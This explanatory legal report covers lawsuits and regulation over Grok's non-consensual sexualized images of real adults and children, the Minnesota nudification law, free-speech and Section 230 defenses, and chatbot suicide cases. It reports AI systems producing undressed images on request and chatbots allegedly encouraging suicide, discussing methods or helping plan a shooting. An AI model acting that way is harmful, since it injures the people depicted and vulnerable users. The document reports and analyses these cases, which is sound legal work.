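The plaintiff in *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp* (2026) posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on X on 2 January and found the next day that Grok had altered it and published the result, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. She wants to represent everyone in the United States whom Grok showed in a sexualized image without consent. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* lists defective design, negligence, defamation and appropriation of her likeness among her claims.

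Doe mainly argues that xAI left out safeguards that its competitors use. She alleges that OpenAI and Google remove sexual material from their training data, and that AI companies commonly block suspicious prompts and check finished images before showing them. By her account, xAI either skipped these steps or did them badly. She also points out that on 24 July 2025, eleven days before Grok Imagine launched, an xAI employee posted that the company "urgently" needed people for its safety team. The post suggests that xAI knew it was short of people to build safeguards, though it doesn't prove that Grok had none.

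She also quotes instructions that xAI published for Grok, which placed "no restrictions on adult sexual content" unless other instructions said otherwise. A separate instruction prohibited creating CSAM. The name of the file she cites refers to the reasoning version of Grok 4.1, so her lawyers may have to show that the instructions also applied to the image tool.

The comparison with competitors is less one-sided than Doe suggests. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that in 2025 Google, OpenAI and xAI all updated their image tools in ways that let users strip people down to bikinis. Google's and OpenAI's filters had evidently failed too, at least for a while. By July 2026 their chatbots refused the prompt "put her in a bikini", and a free version of Grok returned an error. Doe has better support for January 2026,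 when Reuters reporters tried requests that ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused and Grok usually fulfilled.

The case now has four plaintiffs, one of them a man who had posted a shirtless photograph. An Ohio plaintiff alleges that Grok published at least six altered images of her in two days. The fourth plaintiff, who doesn't claim to have used X, alleges that a relative used Grok to sexualize pictures of her as a child and that these images never appeared on X. Her claim therefore doesn't depend on the public replies that made the other plaintiffs' images visible.

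xAI tried to make the plaintiffs reveal their names. On 30 July a judge refused, finding their fear of harm and retaliation reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. This matters beyond the one case, because a woman who has to sue under her own name may lead more people to the pictures she wants removed. Many would probably decide not to sue.

xAI also asked the judge, P. Casey Pitts, to pause the case during related criminal proceedings or send it to Texas. He declined to do either on 28 September, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The ruling keeps the case in San Jose but doesn't decide whether Grok was defective, and the lawsuit is still only a proposed class action.

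### Why xAI wants to be sued in Texas

Since November 2024, X's terms of service have required users to bring federal lawsuits in the Northern District of Texas, although X is headquartered in a different district. Republican presidents appointed 10 of that district's 11 active judges, Fortune (2026) reports, and a plaintiff's choice of courthouse there affects which judge gets the case. Neither Musk nor X has explained the choice of district. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told KQED it was "a form of judge shopping".

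xAI argued that the three plaintiffs who use X had accepted the terms by clicking "Got it" on a notice, twice each, and continuing to use their accounts. Their lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen. They added that the man had joined in 2009, when the terms didn't bind users to future changes. In August, in a separate privacy case, another San Jose judge refused to enforce Grok's own terms because its sign-up and chat screens didn't make them conspicuous enough, according to PPC Land.

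St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, has had less success keeping her lawsuit out of Texas. She alleges that Grok altered a photograph of her at 14 to show her in a bikini. St. Clair, who is Jewish, also alleges that it made sexualized images of her as an adult, including one in a bikini covered with swastikas, Newsday reports. xAI replied only "Legacy Media Lies" when the Associated Press asked about the lawsuit.

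In January a federal judge in New York denied an emergency order to a woman suing xAI over Grok's sexual images, but told the company to explain why he shouldn't grant an injunction, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI’s Removal* (2026). He also asked why the case shouldn't go to Texas. By July the court had decided to send it there. Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026) reports that the court refused to delay the move while she asked an appeals court to intervene.

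xAI has also sued St. Clair. Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026) lists that case as a contract dispute before Judge Reed O'Connor in Texas. xAI claims that she broke its terms of service by suing in New York. She has asked the court to throw the case out, calling it "jurisdictional bullying". In August xAI asked the court to keep it alive, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*.

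Her case shows that a plaintiff suing a large company can spend months arguing over which court should hear the claim, and pay for a second case, before any court considers the harm. These arguments have no bearing on whether Grok made the pictures she describes.

### The Tennessee teenagers and Stability AI

Three teenagers from Tennessee filed *Jane Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp* in March 2026. Their law firm, Lieff Cabraser, alleges that a man used an app on his phone to turn real photographs of them into sexually explicit images and videos, which he traded online for similar material showing other minors. Police have since arrested him. The teenagers are suing under California law, a federal trafficking law, and Masha's Law, which lets victims of child sexual abuse material seek damages.

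The firm originally attributed the images to xAI's technology, which it said xAI licensed to outside apps. In July the plaintiffs added Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, and alleged that the man's app relied on its tools. Both companies' models may have been involved, or the lawyers may not know which model made which picture. A victim often cannot tell whose system altered her photograph. Grok's public replies on X were easier to attribute because they carried Grok's name.

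Two more plaintiffs joined in July, including a Wyoming woman in her twenties. She alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 explicit images and videos from one photograph taken when she was around 11. xAI reportedly sent a single report about her to NCMEC, the clearinghouse for suspected child abuse material. She alleges that the report contained none of the images, and that xAI didn't supply the man's internet address even after officials asked for it several times. If so, the report would be an example of the unusable ones that NCMEC has complained about.

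Annika Martin, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, told NPR that police had told this woman her stepfather chose Grok because it was more responsive to his prompts than other AI models. This account is secondhand and comes from someone with an interest in the case, so it needs confirmation. But it suggests that other companies' restrictions hindered him and Grok's didn't, which bears directly on whether filters prevent harm.

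The claim against Stability AI matters to publishers of uncensored models. Stability AI releases model weights, so it generally can't see what users request and can't easily stop them from removing restrictions. The plaintiffs say the company could still have limited what the models were able to draw. Their example is Stable Diffusion 2, which Stability AI released in 2022 after removing sexual material from the training data. Some users objected, and one called the change censorship.

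An academic study found that a later version produced a higher proportion of sexual content, and that version 2 was much less popular than the models before and after it. Martin argues that Stability AI dropped the restriction to win users back. The timing fits her explanation, but version 2 may have been unpopular for other reasons. Stability AI calls any suggestion that safety is not a priority "categorically wrong" and says it has robust safeguards.

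Publishers such as Cognitive Computations tell users that responsibility for a model's output is theirs alone. A ruling against Stability AI would weaken that position for image models, because it would hold a publisher responsible for choices it made before anyone downloaded the weights. The ruling wouldn't automatically extend to text models, because a publisher can remove nude pictures from an image model's training data, but a text model can write an abusive scene by combining ordinary words and ideas.

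### Whether Grok or its user made the picture

In her lawsuit, MuslimGirl.com founder Amani Al-Khatahtbeh most directly challenges the idea that Grok is only a tool. Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that she had posted a photograph of herself in a fur coat and hijab. She alleges that several accounts asked Grok to sexualize it, and that Grok posted pictures of her in bikinis and lingerie, including one without her hijab. She says that after she reported the images, X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else.

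She argues in her complaint that "a user prompt is a request for material; it is not the material itself." American law generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. If Grok's user made the picture, X was only hosting it, but if Grok made it, the companies published their own material and may lose that protection.

Al-Khatahtbeh says she never had an account with xAI or agreed to its terms. That may help her keep the case out of Texas, although she does use X, which has its own terms. She is asking for up to $250,000 per violation, the most a California law on sexual images allows when a defendant acted with malice. She also wants the court to make Grok refuse requests to undress identifiable people, which could matter more than the money to people who haven't sued.

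xAI takes the opposite view in its July lawsuit against a user whom it accuses of trying to make explicit deepfakes. It is suing him in a Texas federal court for breaking its terms of service, and Brittain reports that it wants damages and an order barring him from Grok. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, points out that the company is blaming a user while other plaintiffs are blaming the company.

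Both could be right, because a user can break the law with a product that its maker designed carelessly. A judgment against the user wouldn't settle what xAI owes the people in the pictures. xAI's lawsuit may even help those people, because it also alleges that the user created sexual imagery of adults without their consent. If he made it with Grok, xAI has described a failure of its own safeguards.

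### Why the states focus on safety promises

*Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two states are the first to sue over the images. The city of Baltimore had sued eight months earlier. Other states had already put pressure on xAI. California, for example, opened an investigation in January and demanded that xAI stop producing the images (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026).

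Both states accuse the companies of misleading consumers about safety. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports that the lawsuits cite assurances of "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation. Virginia also says X's January statements about new restrictions were deceptive because people could still make the images with Grok's separate app and website, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). In response, X's safety team blamed users who got around the safeguards.

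Missing filters matter in both cases, but mostly as evidence that the assurances were false. Deception is easier to argue than a legal duty to filter, because every state bans deceptive business practices, while few laws specify which content restrictions an AI company must have. To prove deception, a state can compare what the company published with what Grok did. To prove that a filter was legally required, it would also have to convince a court of what the filter should have blocked and how well it should have worked. A court is also likely to protect a false claim about a product less than a company's choices about what its model will generate.

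The deception argument covers only some of the people harmed. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, says in his office's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX* that he is acting for millions of Virginians with X accounts whom the company misled. A woman who never joined X or read its rules wasn't misled by them, but Grok could still generate images of her undressed. She needs a claim like Al-Khatahtbeh's, which doesn't depend on a promise.

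The total penalty depends on how courts count violations. Oregon wants the court to count each misleading statement, omission and unconscionable tactic separately. Popular AI reports that the maximum is $2,500 for each willful violation in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon. A thousand violations would cost at most $2.5 million in Virginia and $25 million in Oregon. SpaceX could easily afford either sum, but a startup the size of Nomi, which has seven employees, might not survive it.

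### A company that promises no filters

A company that adds a weak filter and boasts about it may face a stronger deception claim than one that truthfully advertises an unfiltered product. This creates an awkward incentive to leave filters out.

A company that is honest about its filters can still face other claims. Oregon also argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was in itself an unconscionable practice. In *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026), the city makes a separate claim of unfair practices, "independently of deception". It argues that people can't reasonably avoid the harm, because Grok can make degrading pictures of them without their knowledge or participation.

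That argument would work equally well against an image service that had promised nothing. It is much weaker against a text chatbot whose adult users knew what they were getting, since they could have avoided the risk by choosing another product. It is stronger if the user is a child or in a suicidal crisis.

Most companies make some promises about their products. Baltimore's case relies heavily on X's rules and xAI's acceptable-use policy, which bans pornographic depictions of real people. Most services have similar terms. Venice offers a safe mode that parents can lock, and Nomi has said that it is for adults only and that it was strengthening its defenses. A state could compare any of these statements with how the product behaves.

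xAI's case against its user depends on terms that forbid what he allegedly did, while Baltimore cites the same kind of terms as evidence that xAI misled the public. A company that deleted these terms would lose the rules it needs to act against abusive customers, so it is safer to keep them and describe accurately how well it enforces them.

Advertising a lack of filters can also help a plaintiff show that a company knew what it was doing. Virginia quotes xAI's early boast that Grok would answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject. In January, a group of attorneys general wrote to xAI that the ability to make nonconsensual intimate images appeared to be "a feature, not a bug", according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office. Marketing a mode that produces nudity is stronger evidence of a plan to make such images than the boast about questions, which is weak evidence.

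Companies with many filters can face the same accusation of deception. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging deceptive safety claims and dangerous AI development, according to AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). The case concerns an attack by experimental AI agents, not what a chatbot said to a user.

### Regulators outside the United States

Governments abroad acted faster than the American states. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026 and restored access within weeks, after X told them about new safeguards. A national block also removes harmless uses, and people can get around it with a VPN, but it gives a company an immediate reason to negotiate.

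Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X the same month under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. The European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act, which allows up to 6%. Opening an investigation isn't a finding that a company broke the law. Both laws require large platforms to assess and reduce certain risks, so regulators don't have to find a false promise before examining whether X prepared for misuse of Grok.

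Foreign law may already have affected what Grok would draw. X announced in January that it would block images of real people in revealing clothing where such images were illegal. Doe alleges that this reduced the images in Britain but did "nothing" to stop them in the United States. "Nothing" is probably an exaggeration, since The New York Times found that Grok on X was by then ignoring most requests for bikini images. Still, a company that can apply a restriction in one country will find it hard to argue that it is technically impossible in another.

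Australia's eSafety sent legal notices to the companies behind four companion apps, including Nomi, requiring them to answer questions about their safeguards. As a result, gaps in Nomi's safeguards, such as its lack of safety staff, became public.

eSafety didn't test what the companies told it, so the notices are better evidence of missing safeguards than of working ones. A company has little reason to invent the absence of a safety team. Notices also have an advantage over lawsuits, because the regulator can question a small company before anyone has been hurt or found a lawyer.

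### Suits against companies that had filters

Families have also sued Character.AI and OpenAI, whose chatbots did restrict content. Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Seltzer III, brought the best-known case against Character.AI, and in 2025 a judge let most of her claims proceed. Character.AI later settled with her and several other families. A settlement doesn't require a court to decide what caused a death, so these settlements don't establish whether a better filter would have prevented one.

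Futurism reported in October 2026 that Character.AI had declared bankruptcy after facing lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. The lawsuits may have contributed, but so may the high cost of running companion apps. Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company and leaves plaintiffs with unsettled claims waiting alongside its other creditors. People harmed by a small unfiltered service could face the same problem even with a strong case.

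Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 after the 16-year-old killed himself. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI has answered that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be true, in which case repeated referrals weren't enough while the conversation remained dangerous.

These cases make it harder to blame unfiltered systems in particular. The plaintiffs suing xAI say it left out safeguards, and the families suing OpenAI and Character.AI say safeguards failed or were the wrong kind, but both groups allege negligence and defective design. A long, intimate conversation can hurt someone even on a service that blocks sexual content, so the filters may have little to do with the injury.

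The difference between filtered and unfiltered systems is clearer for images. In the Reuters test, other chatbots with image filters refused the requests that Grok granted, which prevented those pictures. No comparable test shows that a filtered companion chatbot would have prevented a particular death.

### What the number of lawsuits measures

The number of lawsuits over an AI system is a poor measure of its danger, most obviously because some systems are downloaded far more than others. Character.AI had about 425 times as many downloads as Nomi. Even if Nomi were ten times as dangerous per download, and lawsuits rose in proportion to danger, Character.AI would still face about 42 lawsuits for each one against Nomi.

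Lawyers in injury cases often work for a share of the winnings, so they also look for a defendant that can pay. SpaceX can pay a large judgment, but a volunteer who uploads uncensored models probably can't, and may also be anonymous or live in another country.

Lawyers also need evidence. Grok published its pictures under its own name, with the date and the request attached. Someone hurt by a private conversation needs to have saved it, and someone targeted with a downloaded model may never learn that an AI system was involved. Lawsuits are therefore an especially poor guide to the harm uncensored models cause. Of the cases above, only the claim against Stability AI involves downloadable models, and Stability AI is one of the best-known companies in the field.

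The law makes some harms easier to sue over than others. California's law on sexual images lets plaintiffs recover at least $1,500 per violation without proving a financial loss. A man whose companion app deepened his depression can't claim a similar minimum sum, and would have to show that the app made him worse.

Doe, Al-Khatahtbeh, Baltimore and the two states all cite the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of Grok's output in their complaints, but these five citations add no evidence for it beyond the original study. OPB notes that both state lawsuits also draw heavily on news investigations.

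Complaints also contain mistakes, because lawyers write them to persuade and no court has yet checked them. One paragraph of Baltimore's complaint describes the Times' estimate of 1.8 million images as covering women, men and children, although the newspaper counted only women. The city also says xAI promised that spicy mode wouldn't accept photographs of real people. The website it cites doesn't appear to belong to xAI, and if someone else made the promise, xAI can't have deceived anyone by breaking it.

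The most useful evidence may come later, when plaintiffs can demand internal records and question employees under oath. xAI's logs could show how many requests Grok refused each day, and whether the company loosened a filter just before the surge in late December. That would help separate the filter's effect from that of the new editing button, which outsiders can't do from the published pictures. If the companies settle first, the public may never see those records.

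## Free speech as a defense in court

No American court has settled whether the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes or what an image generator draws. The amendment restrains only governments, but it can also defeat a private lawsuit, because a court order to pay damages for speech is a government action. Two cases have come closest to an answer. The company behind Character.AI raised the defense when the mother of a teenager who killed himself sued it, and later settled with her. xAI is using the defense to challenge a Minnesota law against tools that undress people in images, and an appeals court put that law on hold in October 2026.

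### Whether output is speech, and whose

The argument that chatbot output is speech starts with a 2011 Supreme Court ruling on video games. In Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association, the court ruled that games deserve First Amendment protection because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot. Clay Calvert, who writes about the First Amendment for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) that chatbots also communicate ideas. Users influence what a chatbot writes, but the court noted in Brown that readers of choose-your-own-adventure books also decide what happens next.

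Opponents reply that speech needs a speaker who means something by it. TLPC, a technology-law clinic at the University of Colorado, told the court in the Character.AI case that a language model has no human intent and produces text by statistical methods. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* reaches the same conclusion, drawing on a well-known 2021 article that compared language models to parrots.

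That objection works against a chatbot's own right to speak, but a company can also invoke people's rights. EFF, a digital-rights group, argued in a joint brief that a chatbot's output can reflect the choices of the people who built it and the people using it. The right may also belong to the listener. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the readers' rights, so it didn't need to decide whether the foreign authors had any.

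EFF offers a practical reason to protect listeners, warning that without any protection for chatbot output, the government could ban chatbots that criticize it. Barthold (2026) similarly argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that courts should treat output as speech because the alternative is to let officials decide what AI may answer. These are strong arguments against political censorship of chatbots, but they don't show that a company should never have to pay damages for what its chatbot told someone.

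A company that disowns its model's output has the weakest claim to be the speaker. Cognitive Computations, for example, calls the user the creator of whatever its Dolphin model writes. That position may help the group if a victim sues, but makes it hard for the group to argue that the words are its own expression.

### Speech that loses protection

Even if AI output counts as speech, the government can punish a few kinds of speech, including defamation, obscenity and incitement (words intended and likely to cause immediate lawbreaking). Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that a court ordered Google in July to defend a lawsuit over false statements by its AI.

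Encouraging suicide doesn't fit any of these kinds neatly. Suicide is not generally a crime in the United States, so urging someone to do it isn't incitement to break the law. In 2014, Minnesota's Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on encouraging or advising suicide but kept the ban on assisting it. The case was about a man who had urged strangers online to kill themselves.

If a court applied that distinction to a companion app, it might protect the message in which Nomi praised Al Nowatzki's courage but not instructions for a method. The law would then not cover this kind of encouragement, which word filters also miss.

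A free speech defense is unlikely to protect sexual images of real children. In 2002 the Supreme Court protected some computer-generated pictures of invented children, provided they weren't obscene, partly because no child was abused to make them. It didn't extend that reasoning to altered photographs of real children, which harm the child shown.

Images of adults are harder to classify. In 2020, Minnesota's Supreme Court upheld a law against sharing real intimate pictures without consent. The court accepted that the law restricted protected speech, applied the strictest test for such restrictions, and found that the state had a good enough reason. A ban on faked pictures may have to pass the same test.

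### What the judge decided in Garcia

Megan Garcia alleged that her 14-year-old son became addicted to Character.AI and fell in love with a chatbot imitating a *Game of Thrones* character. She alleged that the chatbot urged him to "come home" moments before he killed himself.

Character Technologies, which runs the app, asked the judge to dismiss the lawsuit. It cited earlier cases in which plaintiffs blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and the game Dungeons & Dragons. The company's lawyer wrote that "the medium makes no difference", according to Courthouse News. AEI's *Free speech or culpable conduct when role playing chatbots allegedly harm minors* explains that the company also argued a victory for Garcia would violate its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, partly because she wanted the court to order changes to the app.

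Garcia replied that the First Amendment protects speech and not predictive text, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025). She also argued that even if the output was speech, the amendment wouldn't protect the harmful kind that led to her son's death.

On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She was "not prepared" to hold that the language model's output was speech "at this stage", according to an Associated Press report republished by Middle Tennessee State University. She wrote that the company had failed to explain why words strung together by a language model are speech. But she also ruled that the company could assert its users' right to receive the output.

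Conway therefore left the question open. Courthouse News overstated her ruling when it reported that she had said language models are not speech. In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman points to the words "at this stage" and suggests that the company's lawyers would take them as an invitation to try again later in the case.

Calvert thinks Conway asked the wrong question. She relied on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about whether a platform makes human editorial choices when it lets software decide what to do with other people's posts. But Conway had already accepted that the rights at stake were the users', so whether a human had chosen the words should have mattered much less. This criticism of her reasoning is persuasive, but it doesn't show that the company should have won.

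FIRE wanted an appeals court to step in immediately, although a company has no automatic right to appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), FIRE warned that early rulings on a new technology can become the default for decades. TLPC had urged the court to wait for evidence about how the chatbot worked. Waiting was reasonable, since a judge who doesn't know how much a company shapes its chatbot's replies can't easily decide whether those replies are the company's speech.

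The parties settled before presenting evidence, so nobody decided whether the output was speech, whether it belonged to an unprotected category, or whether the app caused the death. Other judges can cite Conway's order but don't have to follow it.

A widow suing OpenAI has told a federal court that the company can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. She alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack at Florida State University in which her husband died.

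### Suing over the design

Conway also treated Character.AI as a product, at least where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. This approach appeals to plaintiffs because they can argue that a company built something dangerous and don't have to show that particular words were unlawful. Calvert objects that the lawsuit was still about whether a chatbot's words caused harm.

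Which view is right depends on the defect. Someone can object to a missing age check, or to a setting that keeps sending unprompted messages to a user who has just mentioned suicide, without objecting to anything the chatbot wrote. A missing content filter is different because the filter's whole purpose would have been to block certain words or pictures. Product law therefore helps least with complaints about missing filters, which are the most common complaints about unfiltered systems.

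A missing helpline notice falls somewhere in between. A law requiring one can also raise a First Amendment problem because it makes the company say something, but American courts are usually more lenient about rules that make businesses state plain facts.

### Section 230 and generated content

Section 230, a 1996 law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information somebody else provided. It doesn't protect a service that is even partly responsible for creating or developing the content.

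A chatbot composes its own answers, so Section 230 probably doesn't cover most of them. The two legislators who wrote it, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said that it doesn't cover generative AI. But the courts haven't settled the question, including in Garcia.

A company could reply that the user supplied the content by writing the prompt, a claim Amani Al-Khatahtbeh disputes in her lawsuit. That argument is plausible when a chatbot repeats a paragraph the user pasted in, but much less so when Grok draws a body that wasn't in the photograph. Hugging Face probably has a better claim to protection for the models it hosts, because other people make and upload them.

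The First Amendment and Section 230 are awkward to use together as defenses. A company that claims the output as its own speech admits that it helped create that output, which takes the company outside Section 230's protection. If it says that the user created the output, it may keep that protection but has to rely on someone else's right to free speech. xAI told the Minnesota court that users create Grok's images, and the state has used this statement against the company.

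### Minnesota's law on undressing tools

Minnesota's law, which took effect on 1 August 2026, forbids companies to let people use their websites, apps or software to "nudify" a picture. The law covers an altered picture if it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original didn't show, and is realistic enough that a reasonable viewer would believe the part belonged to that person. Intimate parts include the inner thigh and the breast of any human being, according to Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on*.

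Minnesota legislators passed the state's ban on AI nudification by 197 votes to 1, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). Three women had told legislators about a man they knew and trusted who made sexual images of them and dozens of others, and one of the three women missed two months of work.

The penalty is up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. A company can be liable even if it didn't know about the picture or intend to allow it. In TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*, xAI calculates what a business would owe if its users made 100,000 such images:

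100,000 × $500,000 = $50 billion

This figure assumes the maximum penalty every time, which a court might never impose. But SpaceX has set aside just over $500 million for possible losses in lawsuits, and even 1% of the maximum would use up nearly all of that.

xAI argues that the law is overbroad, meaning that it forbids too much lawful speech along with the images it is meant to stop. The state answers in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

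| xAI's example | The state's answer |
|---|---|
| Shirtless men and people in swimwear | The law should cover a clothed person whom AI puts in a swimsuit, because that person didn't choose to appear that way |
| Satire, such as two politicians as sumo wrestlers | Realistic fakes are the target, and people can still make satire with tools that require human skill, such as Photoshop |
| Adults who alter pictures of themselves | They can take a nude photograph instead |

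The state has the stronger argument about swimwear. Many of the women Grok depicted complained about bikini pictures, and a law limited to full nudity would have done little to help them.

Its answer on satire is weaker. The law's test is whether the body part looks real, not whether anyone would believe the scene. A picture of a governor as a sumo wrestler could be an obvious joke and still meet that test if the chest looks real. People could still make the joke in Photoshop, but only if they know how to use it.

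xAI's strongest example is consent, since an adult who alters her own picture has injured nobody. Its lawyer told the court that Minnesota could fix the law by focusing on consent and distribution, and by protecting companies that act in good faith. The state objects to a focus on distribution because it believes the harm begins when someone makes the picture. An exception for consent wouldn't conflict with that belief, although a company would need a way to check that the person uploading a photograph is the person in it.

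### Whether xAI has any speech to defend

The state first argues that xAI isn't speaking, because it only supplies a tool and its own complaint describes the results as images "that users create". The state adds that xAI can't defend its users' rights either, because it forbids them to undress real people and has sued a user for allegedly doing so. This second argument is convincing for users who want images that xAI bans, but less so for someone who wants a picture of a shirtless politician, which xAI may allow.

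The two sides also disagree about how strict the court should be. If a law targets speech because of its content, the state must show that no less restrictive law would work as well. If a law regulates something else and only incidentally affects speech, the test is easier to meet. Minnesota says it is regulating a feature of a tool. But someone has to look at the picture to know whether the law forbids it, so the law looks like a rule about content. The state cites a Supreme Court ruling that needing to look at the content does not settle the question.

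The tool argument could also affect people who publish model weights. The state's precedents include a 2026 appeals-court ruling that computer code for making 3D-printed guns wasn't expressive. Model weights are more like that code than like a book, since nobody downloads them to read. If other courts agreed, a publisher might have no free-speech defense for releasing the weights, even if some of what the model later wrote was protected.

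xAI doesn't dispute that Minnesota has a strong interest in stopping these images. It says that existing laws already do the job, including the federal Take It Down Act, which gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after someone reports it. The state replies that somebody must first find the picture, and that more than half of victims don't know who made it. For a picture that its maker never posts, a removal law does nothing.

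The US Justice Department gave xAI partial support on 18 August but took no position on whether the judge should block Minnesota's law, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban*. The department pointed out that federal law punishes only people who act knowingly, applies when an adult hasn't consented, and exempts matters of public concern, while Minnesota's law has none of these limits. It also complained that separate state rules could slow the AI industry. That complaint isn't about speech and would apply equally to a carefully written state law.

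### The rulings so far

On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law, but he did not decide whether it violates the First Amendment. According to Gizmodo, he called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for the state's motion to dismiss the case.

Frank refused because xAI hadn't shown irreparable harm, meaning damage that a later victory couldn't repair. The company sued almost three months after the governor signed the law and days before it took effect. Frank wrote that if xAI had feared such harm, it would have acted sooner. He also found that the balance of harms "steeply" favored the state.

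xAI had told the court that it would suspend features for users in Minnesota, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that the judge took the changes to Grok into account. They show that xAI can comply in a single state. They may also have cost users there some lawful images, which is the kind of loss that overbreadth arguments are about.

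xAI appealed, and on 2 October the federal appeals court in St. Louis stopped Minnesota from enforcing the law while the case continues, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

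Appeals courts usually consider who is likely to win before granting such a request, so the order is encouraging for xAI. But it doesn't show which argument persuaded the judges, or whether they were worried about speech or the size of the penalties. Earlier in the year, the same court had left another Minnesota deepfake law in force. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports that the court told those challengers it doesn't exist to give guidance on questions a trial court hasn't finished considering.

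### How Europe and Britain weigh speech

European courts apply the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 10 protects freedom of expression but allows restrictions that are necessary in a democratic society to protect the rights of others, and Article 8 protects private life. A judge therefore weighs one person's wish to make a picture against another's privacy, and neither right automatically takes precedence. British courts apply the same articles through the Human Rights Act. By contrast, the US Supreme Court in 2010 described as "startling and dangerous" a general test that weighs the value of speech against its costs.

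A woman whom Grok had undressed in a picture would probably find a free-speech defense easier to answer in London than in St. Louis. A 2025 law made it a crime in England and Wales to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, even if the maker shows it to nobody. The Next Web reports that the European Union is moving to ban undressing apps. xAI's point about consent would still matter in Europe, because stopping an adult from altering her own picture restricts her expression without protecting anyone else's privacy.

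### Lawful output in a bad product

xAI forbids its users to undress real people while arguing in court that Minnesota went too far in banning the tools. These positions are consistent. The court has to decide what a state may punish, and xAI has to decide what Grok should draw.

A court might rule that the First Amendment protects a companion app's chatbot when it praises a suicidal user's courage. Even with that protection, the user could die, and the company would have been free to train the chatbot to answer differently.

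## Rules, contracts and habits that bind smaller developers

A two-person company running a companion app in late 2026 has most of the same legal duties as OpenAI. Laws on companion chatbots, intimate images and CSAM have few exemptions for small firms. The laws that do exempt them mainly cover catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. A developer's role matters more than its size, because most of these duties fall on operators and very few on people who only publish model weights.

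| Law | Who has the duty | Does being small help? |
|---|---|---|
| California's 2025 companion-chatbot law | Operators | No |
| California's 2026 child-safety law | Operators | Only with audits, until 2032 |
| New York's 2025 companion law | Operators | No |
| New York's 2026 law on chatbots and minors | Operators | No |
| US duty to report CSAM | Online services that learn of it | The maximum fine is lower |
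| US Take It Down Act | Platforms where users post content | No |
| EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Publishers who retrain a model heavily | Indirectly, since small projects rarely do that |
| Britain's Online Safety Act | Sites where users share content, and pornography services | No |
| Australia's online-safety codes | Operators and sites that host models | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced models | Yes, below $500 million in revenue |

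### Companion apps in California and New York

California's first law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, covers any person who offers such a platform in the state, according to LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025). The operator must have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, publish details of it, and show a crisis line to users who express suicidal thoughts. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

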